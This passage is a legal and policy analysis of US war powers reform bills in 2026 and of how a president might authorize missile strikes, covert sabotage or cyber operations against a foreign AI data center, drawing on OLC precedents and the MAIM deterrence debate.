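Other members want rules that would apply to future wars. In July 2026, Larson introduced what his office calls the No Funds for Illegal Wars Act. The House bill, *To amend the War Powers Resolution* (2026), would bar federal departments from spending money on hostilities that violate the 1973 statute. The cutoff would be automatic, so opponents would not need a new majority for each war. Federal law also makes it a crime for officials to knowingly and willfully spend money without authority, so the bill would give them a personal reason to ask whether an operation is legal.

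The executive branch's own lawyers would still decide whether the funding cutoff applies. The cutoff and the 60-day clock both depend on the undefined word "hostilities," so an opinion that an operation does not qualify would allow funding to continue. The bill also exempts responses to an imminent attack on "an ally or partner," and Trump defended the June 2025 strike partly as help for Israel.

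Defining "hostilities" would help only if the definition covers one-sided attacks. Representative Melanie Stansbury offered an *Amendment to H.R. 7006* (2026) ten days after the Venezuela raid. It would treat a confrontation in the Western Hemisphere as hostilities if it involves "active exchanges of fire" or violates another nation's sovereignty or US national security. The raid on Caracas plainly qualifies, but the boat strikes might not, because the crews do not shoot back and the attacks take place mostly at sea. A better definition would explicitly include attacks by US forces, whether or not anyone can return fire.

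Even a good definition of hostilities would not settle when they end. In May 2026, after Trump had declared hostilities with Iran over, US forces bombed an Iranian port and a coastal city. An American official said this did not restart the war, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026). Congress would also have to specify how long a pause must last before a new clock can start.

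Two smaller bills deal with procedure. Tom Barrett, a Republican, and Jared Golden, a Democrat, introduced the *War Powers Priority Procedures Modernization Act* (2026) to create priority procedures for joint resolutions. House members can currently force votes only on concurrent resolutions, which probably do not bind the president. The *No War Act* (2026) would stop Congress from funding an unauthorized war with Iran through reconciliation, a budget process that lets the Senate pass a bill without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate.

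In March, Speaker Mike Johnson made the main political objection to such limits when he said that passing a war powers resolution would "empower our enemies" (Axios' *House rejects Iran war powers measure* (2026)). An enemy who knows the date on which US forces must stop may wait for it. This is a real drawback, but it applies equally to any war that depends on public support, and a president can remove it by winning a vote.

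Some critics want Congress to replace the War Powers Resolution rather than amend it, including Nixon (2026) in *25 Years of the Post–9/11 War Powers Presidency*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. The Brookings participants doubted that an overhaul could pass soon. Bridgeman favored putting single reforms, such as a much shorter clock or a right to sue, into the annual defense bill. She suggested writing them without mentioning Iran, or delaying their start, so that members would be voting on presidents in general and not on Trump. Congress repealed the Iraq authorizations through a defense bill in December 2025, but presidents had largely stopped needing them.

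### Law and politics as restraints

Goldsmith doubts that law restrains presidents. After the June 2025 strikes, he wrote that he did not know whether they were constitutional, although he has studied the subject for decades. The Supreme Court has ruled on almost nothing in this area except a president's duty to resist an invasion or rebellion, and scholars disagree about what the Constitution's text means.

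He is confident that the framers would not have expected a president to order such an attack alone. But he thinks they may have relied mainly on Congress's control of money and the army to restrain presidents, and Congress has since given presidents an enormous standing force with few conditions. He concluded that in practice Congress and politics are "the only constraints on the president in this context." He disliked this conclusion and called its implications "staggering."

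One good reply is that uncertainty should not favor the president. He needs a source for any power he uses, and Goldsmith doubts that Congress has acquiesced in strikes like those on Iran. If the text is unclear and practice does not settle the question, the natural conclusion is that a president must ask Congress for approval. Goldsmith could answer that the commander in chief clause is the source, once Congress has supplied the forces. That reading is possible, but it would leave Congress's power to declare war with very little effect.

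Law also affects the politics. Anderson gives three reasons a handful of legislators, mostly Republicans, turned against the Iran war in May and June 2026: its growing unpopularity, the success of Trump-backed challengers to sitting Republicans, and Trump's decision to keep fighting past the 60-day deadline. The 1973 statute created both that deadline and the special procedure for forcing the votes.

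Politics is also a slow restraint. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, which many people took as a mandate to end the war, according to Anderson. Strikes continued into December, and even the new majorities will need some Republican votes to pass a limit. Fear of losing an election may discourage a president from starting a long war, but is less likely to stop him from ordering an attack that lasts one night.

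## How a strike on a foreign AI facility could be authorized

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has approved a missile strike on a laboratory that made chemical weapons, and Trump has bombed nuclear plants without congressional approval. Some strategists expect governments to attack or sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects for similar reasons.

### Proposals to sabotage AI projects

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argued that a country might dominate every other country if it alone had "superintelligence," AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Rivals would therefore try to stop such a project before it succeeded, by covert cyberattack or even by bombing data centers. They called the standoff Mutual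 Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

MAIM's name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on preventive sabotage instead of retaliation, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains. The difference matters under US law because nearly everyone agrees that a president can defend the country against a nuclear attack without Congress, while carrying out a MAIM threat means striking first, at a country that may have attacked nobody. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares the idea to the US "preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts."

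Critics doubt that the threats would work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two countries are probably only months apart. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the standoff is stable only while rivals can monitor and damage each other's projects. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND.

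The idea of striking a foreign AI facility has also reached Washington's policy institutes. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) on how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, affects US competition with China. Stokes said at an online event that US agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centers, according to a *South China Morning Post* report quoted by the blogger ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*. The quoted remarks concern preparing for the possibility of strikes, though an AI-generated summary on an OECD website, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), makes them sound like a plan to attack.

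Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the 2026 war, according to Just Security. The war had already begun, so the attacks are not an example of a country starting a war over AI.

None of OLC's published opinions on using force concerns an AI facility, and legal scholars seem to have written little or nothing on whether a president could attack one without congressional approval. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a "significant gap in U.S. strategy." It is mainly about deterring theft and sabotage of American AI, and its examples of responses are sanctions and diplomatic penalties. Any account of how OLC would judge a strike is therefore hypothetical and has to apply the office's reasoning from other cases.

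### How an AI program differs from chemical weapons

Steven Engel's 2018 opinion on Syria is the closest published precedent, because it accepted stopping a dangerous technology as an important national interest. Most of the evidence he gave for that interest has no equivalent for AI:

| Engel's evidence about Syria | A foreign AI program |
|---|---|
| Treaties ban the use, production and possession of chemical weapons | No treaty bans building advanced AI |
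| The Security Council had condemned Syria's chemical attacks | The Security Council has condemned no country for developing AI |
| The United States had "long and consistently objected" to such weapons | American companies build the same technology, with their government's encouragement |
| Syria had repeatedly gassed civilians | The program may not have harmed anyone |
| The targets supported a weapons program | The same computers may serve scientists, banks and hospitals |
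| The danger of nerve gas was not in dispute | Experts disagree about how soon superintelligence could arrive and how dangerous it would be |

A strike could pass the first half of OLC's two-part test despite these gaps, because OLC does not judge the worth of the interests a president claims. A lawyer could describe the interest as keeping a dangerous military capability from a hostile government, then cite the 2018 Syria strike and the June 2025 strikes on Iran.

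The hardest gap to explain away is that the United States is developing the same technology. Engel could at least show that Americans had opposed chemical weapons for decades. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the objection is only that another country might win, the interest is in staying ahead of a rival. That interest is real, and no OLC rule excludes it, but it would apply equally to the rival's new satellites, submarines or chip factories. A careful lawyer would instead rely on a specific danger, such as a system that engineers are using to design biological weapons.

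Civilian uses would not rule out the facility as a target. Engel quoted an intelligence assessment that chemical and biological materials are "almost always dual-use," and did not treat this as a difficulty. A data center is a harder case because civilian and military work may run on the same machines.

The gaps matter more in the second half of the test, where OLC asks what the fighting will be like. If an attack cuts off services that hospitals use, people may die far from the building, and OLC counts the casualties that US forces inflict. A government that regards its program as ordinary research also has more reason to retaliate than one that has just used chemical weapons on a suburb, and other countries have more reason to support it. Treaties and Security Council resolutions can affect how other countries respond to a strike, though not the damage the strike itself does.

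### One data center in one night

Suppose a hostile government without nuclear weapons is using one large data center to train an AI system that can help design biological weapons. US ships in international waters destroy the building with several dozen cruise missiles, killing a few technicians. No American forces enter the country, and the president does not ask Congress for approval.

The president could easily identify national interests to justify a strike. In the Syria opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) listed four that it had previously accepted: protecting Americans and their property, assisting allies, supporting the United Nations and promoting regional stability. A biological weapon could threaten Americans and allies, and its spread could destabilize a region. The president could not cite support for the United Nations without a Security Council decision, but OLC did not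 require such a decision for Syria. If officials feared only that the AI system might someday become dangerous, the case would be weaker on its merits, though OLC would probably not acknowledge this.

The attack would also resemble the Syria strikes in nature, scope and duration, since it would use missiles and no ground troops against one target on one night. OLC would still have to consider escalation. The country could strike nearby US bases, as Iran did in 2025, or use terrorism or cyberattacks. It might also have a nuclear-armed ally, or the data center might belong to a company from another country, as the Amazon sites that Iran attacked did. Before a strike on a Chinese company's data center in the Persian Gulf, OLC would have to predict how both China and the host country would respond.

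Another difficulty is that a trained model is a file, and its developers may keep copies elsewhere. Missiles can destroy specialized chips that take years to replace, so one strike may be enough to delay further training. But to keep the country from ever having such a system, the president may need to attack every building where engineers could run it. OLC should therefore ask what the goal is before it accepts that the operation will last only one night, although its past opinions suggest that it would look mainly at the planned attack.

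The War Powers Resolution would require the president to report to Congress within 48 hours if the attack counted as hostilities. The separate reporting rule for forces that enter foreign territory might not apply, because the ships would stay in international waters and lawyers could argue that an unmanned missile is not a "force." The president would probably report anyway, as earlier presidents did after missile strikes. The resolution's 60-day limit would matter only if the strikes continued. If engineers rebuilt the center and the president bombed it again four months later, he could report the second attack as a separate operation with a new 60-day limit.

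OLC could almost certainly approve this strike under its precedents, and the strike would fit them better than the raid on Caracas did. Critics reject those precedents, so OLC's approval would not establish that the strike is constitutional.

### Several sites in China for weeks

Suppose US intelligence believes AI systems in China have begun designing their own successors without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an "intelligence recursion" and think it would clearly warrant disruption. The president orders three weeks of conventional strikes on six data centers and the power stations that supply them.

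The claimed interest would be at its strongest here. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a powerful state to see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as "an imminent threat to their continued existence." If the intelligence were right, almost no interest could be more important, but a mistake might lead the president to start a war between nuclear powers over a research program. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is difficult to count, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. OLC cannot independently check such a claim and would probably accept it.

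Judged only by the American plan, the campaign might appear to fall short of war in the constitutional sense. It would last three weeks, much less than the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, and the president would plan no invasion, occupation or regime change. But China's response could make it harder to argue that the campaign falls short of war.

*War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*, an article in a University of Chicago law journal, examines why the test becomes stricter against a country like China. OLC regards air and naval strikes as less likely than ground troops to draw the United States into a long war, largely because weak opponents cannot hit back at a similar distance. China can, and it may feel it has to answer even a limited attack to keep its own threats credible.

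The article cites war games from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute, in which China and the United States fought over Taiwan. The games projected 6,900 to 10,000 American casualties in the first four weeks, mostly aviators, sailors and support personnel. Relatively limited American moves at the start quickly led to a major conflict. The players could not use nuclear weapons or fight outside the Pacific, which excluded the worst outcomes. The scenario was a war over Taiwan, not a raid on data centers, so the figures suggest how many casualties escalation could cause but not how likely escalation is.

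Engel approved the Syria strike partly because the military had taken steps to avoid escalation. The same steps would help much less in China:

| Precaution in Syria | The same precaution in China |
|---|---|
| Hit only sites tied to the weapons program | China might still conclude that the United States wanted to cripple its economy or prepare a larger attack |
| Strike at night, when few civilians are nearby | This would reduce deaths at the sites, but power cuts could harm people elsewhere |
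| Avoid the forces of a nuclear-armed ally | The target is itself nuclear-armed |
| Use an existing military channel | Advance notice would help China defend the sites; silence could lead it to mistake the missiles for a nuclear attack |

Legal approval should depend most on the assessment of escalation. An adviser might honestly report that China would probably limit its retaliation to a few American bases, and the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) could then write that full-scale war was unlikely. Because OLC has weighed how likely escalation is but not how bad it would be, it might give very little weight to the remaining chance of nuclear war.

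In the Venezuela opinion, Gaiser argued that the government had no contingency plan for a larger war. The government could not make that argument about a strike on China, because American strategists have treated a conflict with China as a central planning problem for years. Attacking China without a plan for a larger war would be absurd, and having one would be evidence that officials anticipated a war.

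*War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* predicts that executive branch lawyers would come under pressure to adapt the rules in such a case. They could return to President Truman's position that the power to declare war hardly limits the president, or set the threshold for war above the Korean War. Either change would in practice remove the second half of the test, since a direct conflict between nuclear powers is about as clear a case of war as there could be.

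Self-defense is the more likely argument. Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war," so a threat to sabotage the project is defensive. A lawyer could combine this argument with a broad definition of imminence. Executive branch lawyers have already defined an "imminent threat" loosely in a 2011 Justice Department white paper on killing American citizens abroad (Ravert 2026, *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers*).

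The framers' exception was for repelling sudden attacks, and training a model is not an attack. The argument still has some appeal if waiting would make defense impossible. But if acquiring a decisive advantage is itself an attack, China could say the same about American laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that rivals would reason this way, so they propose rules for the standoff. Their theory explains why states might strike, but it does not give a president the authority to order a strike.

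The closest legal analysis of an attack on a nuclear power concerns Russia. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania considered whether a president could order a punitive strike with conventional weapons if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. It found that Article II offered "highly questionable to zero authority." A preventive strike on China's data centers would be harder to justify in one respect, because China would not have used any weapon.

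The president would have to report to Congress within 48 hours under the War Powers Resolution. Sending bombers into Chinese airspace would trigger this duty even if lawyers disputed whether the strike counted as "hostilities," and so would a large reinforcement of US forces in Japan or South Korea. The report would have to estimate the scope and duration of the fighting. If the president wrote that he could not predict them, he would undercut the forecast on which OLC had based its approval.

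The 60-day clock would matter less than it seems. If the strikes ended after three weeks and China did not respond, the president would have met the deadline. If China retaliated, the two countries could easily still be fighting on the sixtieth day, and the fighting would plainly count as hostilities. But Congress could hardly tell US forces to stop defending themselves, and once China fired on Americans, the president could also rely on his least disputed power, the power to repel an attack.

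In its 1995 Bosnia opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel worried that sending ground troops could leave Congress's power to declare war "effectively foreclosed." A single strike on China could have the same effect within an hour, so a congressional vote would have to come first. The risk of escalation makes even one night of bombing in China harder to justify legally than several weeks of bombing in a country that cannot retaliate.

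Such an attack may be unlikely for other reasons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that clear evidence of an "intelligence explosion," in which AI improves itself very quickly, could change this. They also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, offers a framework for judging when the temptation to attack would be greatest. A president would have little time to develop a legal theory at that point, and OLC would probably rely on its existing work.

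### Whether an existing authorization would fit

The 2001 AUMF would not normally authorize a strike in either example, because a government AI laboratory has no link to al-Qaeda or the Taliban. It might if ISIS or another covered group controlled a data center and used it to plan attacks. The target would then be the group's equipment, and it would not matter legally that the equipment ran AI.

### Sabotage under a presidential finding

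A president might prefer an operation that nobody could trace to the United States, such as having agents damage a data center's cooling system or tamper with chips being shipped to it. This would be a covert action under *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093), which defines the term as an activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government does not intend its role to be apparent or publicly acknowledged.

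The procedure has several steps:

1. The president determines that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security.
2. He puts this in a written "finding" that names the agencies taking part. In an emergency he can decide first and sign the finding within 48 hours.
3. He reports the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight people, the leaders of both parties in each house and on each committee, plus anyone else in the leadership he chooses to include.
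4. If he gives no advance notice at all, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

Agencies may not spend money on a covert action without a presidential finding. At least in principle, they must also give the intelligence committees the legal basis for the action on request, whereas OLC can keep an opinion on a military strike from Congress for months. But the committees cannot veto the operation, and members who object can rarely say so in public.

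A finding may not authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a statute, so it is a procedure for using power and does not give the president power to start a war. If sabotage in China carried the same risk of escalation as missiles, OLC would face the same constitutional question. Secrecy might reduce that risk, because a government that has not publicly accused anyone is under less pressure to respond. But secrecy could also increase the risk. Rendall and colleagues warn that after a clandestine cyberattack, a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised.

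The main legal advantage for a president of using the CIA is that the War Powers Resolution applies only to the "United States Armed Forces." In 1973 the Senate rejected Senator Thomas Eagleton's proposal to cover CIA operatives and other civilians in combat. A sabotage operation by CIA officers alone would arguably not require a 48-hour report to Congress or trigger the resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorized hostilities. That argument would be much harder to make if Navy divers placed the explosives.

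The covert action law also has a large exception for "traditional" military activities. According to the Congressional Research Service, the military can carry out operations that look much like covert action but face different oversight. Who carries out the sabotage can therefore determine which members of Congress learn of it.

### Military cyber operations

This choice matters most for cyberattacks. A covert action by cyber means requires a finding and notice to the intelligence committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018). But in 2018 Congress amended section 394 of title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces, to treat clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities. The president would therefore not need a finding for US Cyber Command, the military's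 cyber force, to attack the data center. Section 395 requires the Pentagon to notify the armed services and defense appropriations committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation.

Section 394 affirms that the military may conduct operations in cyberspace "short of hostilities" when properly authorized. In practice, it removes an obstacle to such operations, but it does not authorize any particular attack or change the War Powers Resolution. The president would still rely on Article II or another statute for the attack.

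Whether a cyberattack could ever amount to hostilities is unsettled. One view considers the danger to the people who carry it out. An operator at a keyboard in Maryland faces no hostile fire, so the executive branch's 1975 definition, an exchange of fire between opposing units, would almost never apply. The other view considers the effects. Three attacks on the same data center show why this is more sensible:

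- Operators quietly corrupt the training data, and the finished model performs badly. This resembles espionage more than combat.
- Operators disable the cooling system, and thousands of chips burn out. The damage is similar to that of a small missile strike.
- Operators shut down the regional power grid to stop the data center, and hospital patients die. This could do more harm than bombing the building.

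If all three fell outside the statute because the operators were safe, Congress's time limit would depend on the weapon rather than the harm it did. An effects test would also have drawbacks, because officials may not know in advance how far malicious software will spread, and a 48-hour report to Congress could reveal an operation the target had not noticed. Congress could address the secrecy problem by allowing classified reports.

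Ravert finds that most cyber operations and drone strikes stay below the level of war, and says Congress has trouble overseeing them partly because they happen quickly. He also points to confusion over whether the intelligence or the armed services committees should be responsible. An attack on an AI project could involve both sets of committees, and it might be that neither learns enough to judge the whole campaign.

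### Remote and automated weapons

The administration argued that the boat strikes were not hostilities because they posed little risk to US forces. The Cipher Brief's *Trump’s Latest Military Campaign Tests the Limits of Presidential War Powers* traces this theory to Libya. It would fit an attack on a data center better than it fits most operations, because a commercial building can't return fire.

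Automation would strengthen the claim. If an unmanned vessel launched drones that found the building and chose their own aiming points, a lawyer could argue that nobody had introduced US armed forces into hostilities. That reading is too narrow, because the president and his officers would still have ordered an armed attack with military equipment. But it follows naturally from an argument that considers only the safety of US personnel.

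The argument would not be credible in the China example, because a serious risk of hostile fire is enough to start the time limit. American bases and ships in the western Pacific would face that risk as soon as the first drone hit a Chinese data center, wherever its operator was. The administration could credibly use the argument to avoid the time limit only against a weak country.

### What Congress could enact beforehand

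Congress could authorize a strike before a crisis begins. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put the time from intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If so, Congress would usually have time to vote, and the need for speed would not justify bypassing it. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks the process could take only days or weeks. That would be a good reason to pass a law in advance, since even a president acting alone might struggle to decide that quickly.

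Congress could authorize force in advance, to be used if stated conditions were met. It came close to this in October 1962, when it passed a joint resolution declaring that the United States was determined to prevent the creation in Cuba of a foreign-backed military capability that endangered U.S. security. The Cuban Missile Crisis began less than two weeks later, and President Kennedy cited the resolution when he ordered the naval quarantine. In 2018, Congress passed a narrower measure for cyberspace. It allowed the military to act against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if one of them was conducting a systematic campaign of cyberattacks on the United States, so it would not cover a country that was only training an AI model.

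Defining the trigger would be the hard part. "AGI" is too vague, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. Fully autonomous AI research is more specific, but outsiders may not be able to observe it. The history of the 2001 AUMF suggests that Congress should name the countries and kinds of facility covered, set an end date, and not let the president add new targets alone.

A law authorizing a strike could require the president to certify in writing beforehand what the facility was doing, how confident the intelligence agencies were and how the target might retaliate. He could send the certification to the eight congressional leaders who are notified of the most sensitive covert actions. Congress could also require him to share OLC's written advice with them, and could end the authority after a few days unless both houses voted to continue it. These rules would not guarantee a good decision, but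 they would ensure that someone outside the executive branch read the forecast of retaliation in time to influence the decision.

Congress could bar spending on any attack on an AI facility in a nuclear-armed state unless it specifically votes to authorize the attack. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly proposed a similar rule that would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first without a declaration of war, but Congress has not passed it. An AI law should cover attacks by any method, including cyber operations and unmanned weapons, and define them by their effects, since a ban on "hostilities" would invite the same disputes as the War Powers Resolution. It could also deny money for covert sabotage, because intelligence agencies may not use funds for an activity that Congress has refused to fund.

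Supporters of MAIM could object that a ban would weaken deterrence. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and that depends partly on whether the president has legal authority to carry it out. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* suggests that executive branch lawyers may avoid even admitting that a vote is necessary, for fear of encouraging a rival. But the need for a believable threat also favors going to Congress, because a statute is the hardest presidential authority to dispute. A public authorization might, however, persuade China to hide and harden its data centers, or to prepare an attack on American ones.

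Congress would struggle to enact a prohibition over a veto, and a president could claim that the law does not bind him when he is defending the nation. Congress could weaken that claim by stating that developing or training an AI system is not, by itself, an attack on the United States.
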